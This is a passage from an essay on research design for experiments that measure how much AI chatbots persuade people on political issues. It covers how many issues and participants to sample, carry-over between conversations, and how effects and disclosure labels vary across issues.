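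How far to go depends on what an extra issue costs. List, Sadoff and Wagner (2011) give a rule for experiments that sample people in clusters, such as schools, and it carries over to issues. If each participant costs c and each new issue costs k, the best number of people per issue is

(2σ_y / σ_ψ) × √(k/c).

With the party-cue values, the first part is about 21. If a participant costs $4 and an issue costs $100 to write and test, the rule gives 104 people per issue. A budget of $5,000 pays for ten issues and 1,000 people, with a standard error of 0.131. The standard error would be higher if the same budget were spent on two issues and 1,200 people (0.167) or on 25 issues and 625 people (0.154).

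The best number of people per issue doesn't depend on the budget, so List and colleagues advise choosing that number first and then adding as many clusters (here, issues) as the budget allows. The less each issue costs, the more issues an experiment should include. If a language model drafts the stances and each costs $1, the rule gives about ten people per issue.

### Giving each participant several issues

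Researchers can also get more data by having each person discuss several issues. Suppose everybody discusses K issues, half with a persuasive chatbot and half with a control chatbot. If ρ is the correlation between one person's answers on different issues, the first term of the formula becomes

4σ_y² × (1 − ρ) / (N × K).

The factor 1 − ρ appears because each person serves partly as their own control. Someone who tends to agree with everything raises both averages equally, so that tendency cancels out of the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 people who each see four issues provide as much precision in this term as 5,000 people who each see one. If each person stayed in the same group for all four issues, the 1,000 people would provide only as much precision as 2,500 people who each see one.

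With 50 issues, this would cut the standard error from 0.121 to 0.059. The second term doesn't change, so the gain is much smaller when the list is short. Judd and colleagues recommend giving different participants different stimuli where possible. For example, splitting 30 participants into three groups of ten, each with its own set of 15 stimuli, lets the experiment cover 45 stimuli instead of 15 without any extra work for the participants.

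The calculation assumes that one conversation doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful for politics. Suppose each person has a persuasive conversation about either the minimum wage or basic income and a control conversation for the other, in random order. Suppose arguments for a higher minimum wage also raise support for basic income by 3 points. Everyone in the control group for basic income hears the minimum wage arguments, and half hear them before giving their final rating on basic income. This raises the control group's average by 1.5 points, so the measured effect on basic income is 1.5 points too small.

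Assigning each conversation by a separate coin toss would remove this bias, because the treatment and control groups would be equally likely to have heard the other arguments. But after one conversation with a chatbot that argues for only one side, people may still guess the purpose of the study and resist the second chatbot, or tell it what they think the researchers want to hear.

Fatigue is a further risk. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that small effects may require more than 100 stimuli, and warns that giving one person so many can make their answers less valid. Planned missingness means giving each person only a subset of the stimuli. This works well for photographs, which take seconds to judge, but even a subset of four AI conversations might take most of an hour.

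In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a single issue. Participants rated it on three questions, explained their view in writing, talked to the chatbot or read its message, and then repeated the ratings and explanation. Doing all of this for four issues would demand a lot of participants. A team that uses several issues can compare effects in the first conversation with those in later ones. The first conversation has no carry-over from earlier ones, so its estimate is still usable if the later effects differ.

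### When one issue is enough

Clifford and Rainey defend single-issue experiments as an efficient way to establish that an effect exists. Researchers can pick an issue on which they expect a large effect. In a 2010 study of party cues, for example, Levendusky chose issues on which people had "weak prior beliefs". Researchers can also avoid issues on which participants have already heard the arguments.

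Choosing a favorable issue can greatly reduce the number of participants an experiment needs. Suppose the typical effect is 0.20 on the seven-point scale and the effect on a favorable issue is 0.38, one between-issue standard deviation higher. With a σ_y of 1.87, a team needs about 2,700 people for 80% power on an issue with the typical effect, but only about 760 on the favorable one.

The drawback is a biased estimate of the typical effect. With 1,000 participants, the usual 95% interval extends 0.232 on either side of the estimate. But the estimate is 0.18 too high on average, so the interval misses the typical effect whenever chance raises the estimate by more than another 0.052, or 0.44 standard errors. That happens 33% of the time, which explains the 67% coverage that Clifford and Rainey report. If the typical effect were zero, a researcher who treated the result as evidence about the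 typical effect would wrongly conclude that it was positive in a third of experiments, rather than the intended 2.5%.

Another reason to use a single issue is that some experiments would take a lot of work to repeat on others. Before their eight-week study, Velez and colleagues replayed participants' real conversations to check how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. Each further issue would have needed its own prompt and its own checks. Under List and colleagues' rule, when each issue takes this much work to add, it is better to use few issues with many people on each.

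Clifford and Rainey regard single-issue studies as an important first step that further research should follow. Once an effect is well established on a favorable issue, recruiting another 2,000 people for the same issue would cut the standard error from 0.118 to 0.068 but leave the bias of 0.18 unchanged. Spreading those people over 25 randomly chosen issues would estimate the typical effect without that bias, with a standard error of about 0.09.

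## How much results vary from issue to issue

The number of issues an experiment needs depends on how much effects vary from issue to issue. Many calculations of that number have so far taken their estimate of this variation from research on party cues, but the effects of AI persuasion may vary more or less than those of party cues. Comparisons, such as how much more persuasive one chatbot is than another, can also vary by a different amount than the persuasive effects themselves, so researchers need to measure the two kinds of variation separately.

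### Party cues and styles of argument

The party-cue figure comes from an experiment that Clifford and Rainey ran with Thomas Leeper on 48 policies, sampled at random from questions in American opinion polls. The between-issue spread was 0.18 on a seven-point scale. Because that scale has six steps, this equals 3 points on a 0–100 scale.

*Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (Tappin, 2023) reanalyzed earlier data and reported a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. According to Clifford and Rainey, the spread across those issues was also 0.18. The agreement is reassuring because 34 issues give only a rough estimate of the spread.

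How much a 3-point spread matters depends on the average effect. Suppose the average is 6 points, which matches the 0.36 that Rainey and Clifford gave their artificial data. If effects follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of issues have effects between 3 and 9 points, and party cues push people the wrong way on only 2% of issues. If the average is 3 points, with the same spread, they push people the wrong way on 16%.

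Tappin also asked how much of the disagreement between published party-cue studies comes from their choice of issues. He concluded that the variation between issues is plausibly one-third to two-thirds the size of the variation between studies. The choice of issues could explain up to two-thirds of the disagreement if those fractions are ratios of variances, or between 11% and 44% if they are ratios of standard deviations, which must be squared to give ratios of variances. Either way, two teams using the same method could get quite different results by picking different policies.

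*The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2022) tested which styles of argument persuade best, such as appeals to authority, personal attacks or metaphors. Blumenau and Lauderdale took 12 policy issues in UK politics and wrote an argument in each of 14 styles for both sides of every issue, for a total of 336 arguments. People saw the arguments in pairs and picked the more persuasive one.

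Appeals to authority did well on average, while personal attacks and metaphors did badly, but the differences were modest. Individual arguments within a style differed much more, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Each style had only one text for each side of each issue, so an appeal to authority could have been weak because the style didn't suit the issue or because the text was poor. The study of 24 AI models had several messages per issue, so it could separate these explanations, and it found that effects varied more between messages than between issues.

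People can find an argument persuasive without changing their minds, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with other people. The earlier judgments strongly predicted which arguments changed attitudes and by how much. The arguments had substantial effects on average, but the effects again varied widely across issues.

### The spread of AI persuasion

The 24-model study directly estimated how much the effect of AI-written messages varies between issues. The average effect was 5.8 points, with a between-issue spread of 2.3. The estimate of the spread is imprecise because the study covered only ten issues.

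The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 707 issues, could measure far better how much the effects of conversations vary from issue to issue. The article reports average effects by model, prompt and training method but none for individual issues or policy areas. The researchers did publish aggregated data and code, but withheld the conversations for privacy reasons.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ranked 688 of these stances. The top stance had an adjusted effect of 21.3 points in the earlier study, and the 235th had 10.1. If the 688 estimates follow a normal distribution, those two values imply a rough average of about 8.4 points and a standard deviation of about 4.1.

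The true effects must have a spread of less than 4.1 points, because that figure includes sampling error. The study had 76,977 participants, or about 109 per issue, but the stances outside the first ten had fewer because one of the three experiments concentrated on those ten. Individual ratings vary by about 19 points after adjustment for the first rating, so the error for each issue is at least 19 / √109, or 1.8 points. Removing it leaves a between-issue spread of at most √(4.1² − 1.8²), or about 3.7 points, which is 44% of the average and close to the 40% for written messages. This estimate relies heavily on a single extreme value, so anyone who needs the spread should calculate it from the data.

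### Leaving out one petition at a time

The two 2026 petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues each used eight causes. Six causes appeared in both, including voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers describe the effects in the first experiment as fairly consistent across causes, except in the fundraising clicking task.

In that task, the gain of 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100 (p = 0.015) was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition. This does not establish that the AI increased people's effort for child poverty and little else.

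The average effect of 2.3 clicks had a p-value of 0.015, which implies a standard error of about 0.95. Leaving out one of the eight causes removes an eighth of the participants and raises the standard error to about 1.01, so the average over the other seven must be at least 2.0 clicks to stay significant. A fall of just over 0.3 was enough to lose significance. Leaving out the child poverty petition would cause that fall if its effect was about 4.5 clicks. An estimate for a single cause has a standard error of about 2.7 clicks, so a gap between 4.5 and 2.0 could easily be chance. The child poverty effect may also have been much larger. Reporting the new average and its confidence interval would help readers tell these possibilities apart, because the result loses significance in either case.

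The results of the second experiment, including the 19.7-point rise in petition signing, held up when the researchers left out any one cause. No single petition could have produced that rise. Even if one petition had an effect of 60 percentage points, the other seven would average (8 × 19.7 − 60) / 7, or about 14.

But passing this check doesn't mean that the causes had similar effects. Suppose the AI raised signing by 10 points on four causes and by 29.4 on the other four. The average is 19.7, and leaving out any one cause moves it only to 18.3 or 21.1. Yet the effects have a standard deviation of almost 10 points, and the AI is almost three times as effective on half the causes as on the other half. Leaving out one issue at a time shows only whether the average depends on a single issue, so a researcher who wants to know how much effects vary has to estimate their spread.

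### A disclosure that worked on all 60 issues

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points on average, and the estimates showed a reduction on all 60 issues. If these estimates had come from 60 separate and precise experiments, we could say with 95% confidence that disclosure fails to reduce persuasion on no more than about 5% of similar issues. They did not, so they support a much weaker conclusion.

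Each issue had only about eight people per group, which gave a standard error of about 9.5 points, so partial pooling pulled every issue's estimate towards the average reduction.

The smallest of the 60 pooled reductions was 2.0 points, about what we would expect if the true effect of disclosure had a spread of about 4.5 points across issues. With this spread, the model gives an issue's own estimate a weight of only 18%. A pooled estimate would therefore change direction only if disclosure increased persuasion by 30 points among that issue's participants, which would almost never happen.

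However, if the true effects are normally distributed with the same average and spread, disclosure increases persuasion on about four of the 60 issues. The model would still estimate a reduction on all 60 in about 99% of experiments. So when the average reduction is large enough, the design almost guarantees an estimated reduction on every issue, even if disclosure increases persuasion on a few.

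The true spread could also differ a lot from 4.5 points, since data this noisy would be compatible with anything from no spread to about 8 points. If there were no spread, disclosure would reduce persuasion by 6.8 points on every issue, whereas with a spread of 8 points it would increase persuasion on about a fifth of them.

Comparing the two halves of the list gives stronger evidence, because each half had enough participants for its own estimate. Disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the 30 issues that the researchers expected to be less persuadable and by 7.6 on the other 30. The 1.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 5, so it shows little about whether disclosure works better on more persuadable issues. Even the less persuadable half came from the top third or so of the earlier ranking, and an average over 30 issues can't show whether disclosure fails on a few of them.

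The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had an estimated effect of +1.1 points in one half and −0.8 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers ruled out an average effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. But the average could also be near zero if the label added 5 points on some issues and subtracted 5 on others.

To test disclosure separately on each issue, with an 80% chance of detecting a 6.8-point reduction, researchers would need about 255 people per issue across the two groups combined. For 60 issues that is about 15,300 people, ten times as many as took part. With fewer people, researchers could still get a good estimate of how much the effect varies between issues, then report on how many issues disclosure probably has the opposite effect.

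### Whether comparisons travel better

Based on the available figures, comparisons seem to have a limited advantage over absolute effects. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that effects are normally distributed.

| Effect | Average, in points | Spread across issues, in points | Spread as a share of the average | Issues on which the direction would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
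| AI-written message | 5.8 | 2.3 | 40% | Under 1% |
| AI conversation (rough estimate) | 8.4 | At most 3.7 | At most 44% | About 1% at most |
| Doubling a model's size | 0.9 | 0.6 | About 67% | 7% |
| Disclosing the chatbot's instructions (rough estimate) | 6.8 | 4.5 | 66% | 7% |

Measured in points, the benefit of a larger model varies much less between issues than the AI's overall persuasive effect does. The average benefit would usually predict the benefit on a new issue to within a point. But because the benefit is small, it varies more in proportion to its size and is more likely than the overall effect to reverse direction on a new issue.

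Large leads usually keep the same direction from issue to issue. For example, AI was more persuasive than human persuaders on all ten stances tested. Small leads are more likely to reverse, but the rankings of AI models on two issues aren't enough to tell how often that happens.

The effect of disclosure may vary as much between issues as persuasion does, but the estimate of that variation is so uncertain that it could also be very small. Part of the variation may come from measuring the effect in points. Disclosure halved the average shift in opinion. If it does so on every issue, the reduction will be 10 points where the chatbot would have moved people by 20, but only 2 points where it would have moved them by 4. Disclosure may instead remove about the same number of points on every issue. The results from the halves of the 60-issue study don't show which account is right, because both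 predict reductions within the margin of error.

Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested whether people rely less on party cues when they think harder or know more about a policy. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, only information about the policy made a significant difference. It weakened the influence of the cues, but by different amounts on different issues. An experiment on a single policy could therefore have found a large or small effect of informing people, depending on the policy chosen.

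A comparison that holds across issues may also fail when researchers measure a different outcome. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Noise in the estimates pulls such correlations towards zero, but the information prompt is more direct evidence that the two outcomes differ. In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures, with an effect on signatures of 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy.

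### Which issues produce larger effects

If researchers could predict which issues produce large effects, they could generalize from fewer issues. In research on cues, the best-supported predictor is the distribution of existing opinion, which mattered in the nine experiments by Guisinger and Saunders. They argue that single-issue experiments hide this kind of systematic variation.

How much people are persuaded may also depend on how easily they can tell which side of an issue fits their principles. Researchers writing for LSE (2019) found that party cues influenced people less when a policy's ideological direction was obvious than when it was ambiguous. Democrats were willing to follow their party in supporting either a sales tax or an income tax, but became less willing once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people. A chatbot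 usually supplies this kind of information, so it may have more influence on ambiguous issues when it explains what a policy would do.

Issues also differ in how many facts a chatbot can offer. In the disclosure experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted between 69 and 487 fact-checkable claims per issue, with a median of 208. With about 25 conversations on each issue, the chatbot made roughly 3 to 19 claims per conversation, depending on the issue, although it had the same prompt every time. Some of the difference must come from how long the conversations were and how many people happened to get each issue.

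In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion across prompts. If the same relationship held across issues, the effect would be about 5 points larger for the issue with the most claims than for the one with the fewest. It is far from certain that it does, because issues with more available facts may also be ones people have heard more about, a difference that doesn't arise when only the prompt changes. The relationship may not extend to actions either. In both petition experiments, the conversations from which people said they learned most changed attitudes most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures.

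The petition experiments offer a weak test of salience. The second experiment replaced two causes, nuclear war and banks' role in the climate crisis, with two high-salience ones, economic inequality and care for disabled children. Two of the causes kept from the first experiment were also high-salience, so half of the causes in the second were. If salience made people much harder to persuade, the effect on signing should have fallen, but it rose from 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points. The AI models and most of the prompts also changed, which could have hidden a negative effect of salience. The information prompt was used in both experiments, and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16.

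To be statistically significant, a feature such as salience would need a correlation of at least 0.71 with the persuasive effects across eight causes, but only 0.08 across 688 stances. Researchers could rate the stances in the 707-issue study for salience, party division and the number of available facts, then test how well each feature predicts the persuasive effect while holding the others constant. They could fit a statistical model on half of the stances and check its predictions on the rest. The issues would still differ in ways that nobody had rated, so the model would be better at predicting where AI is persuasive than at explaining why.
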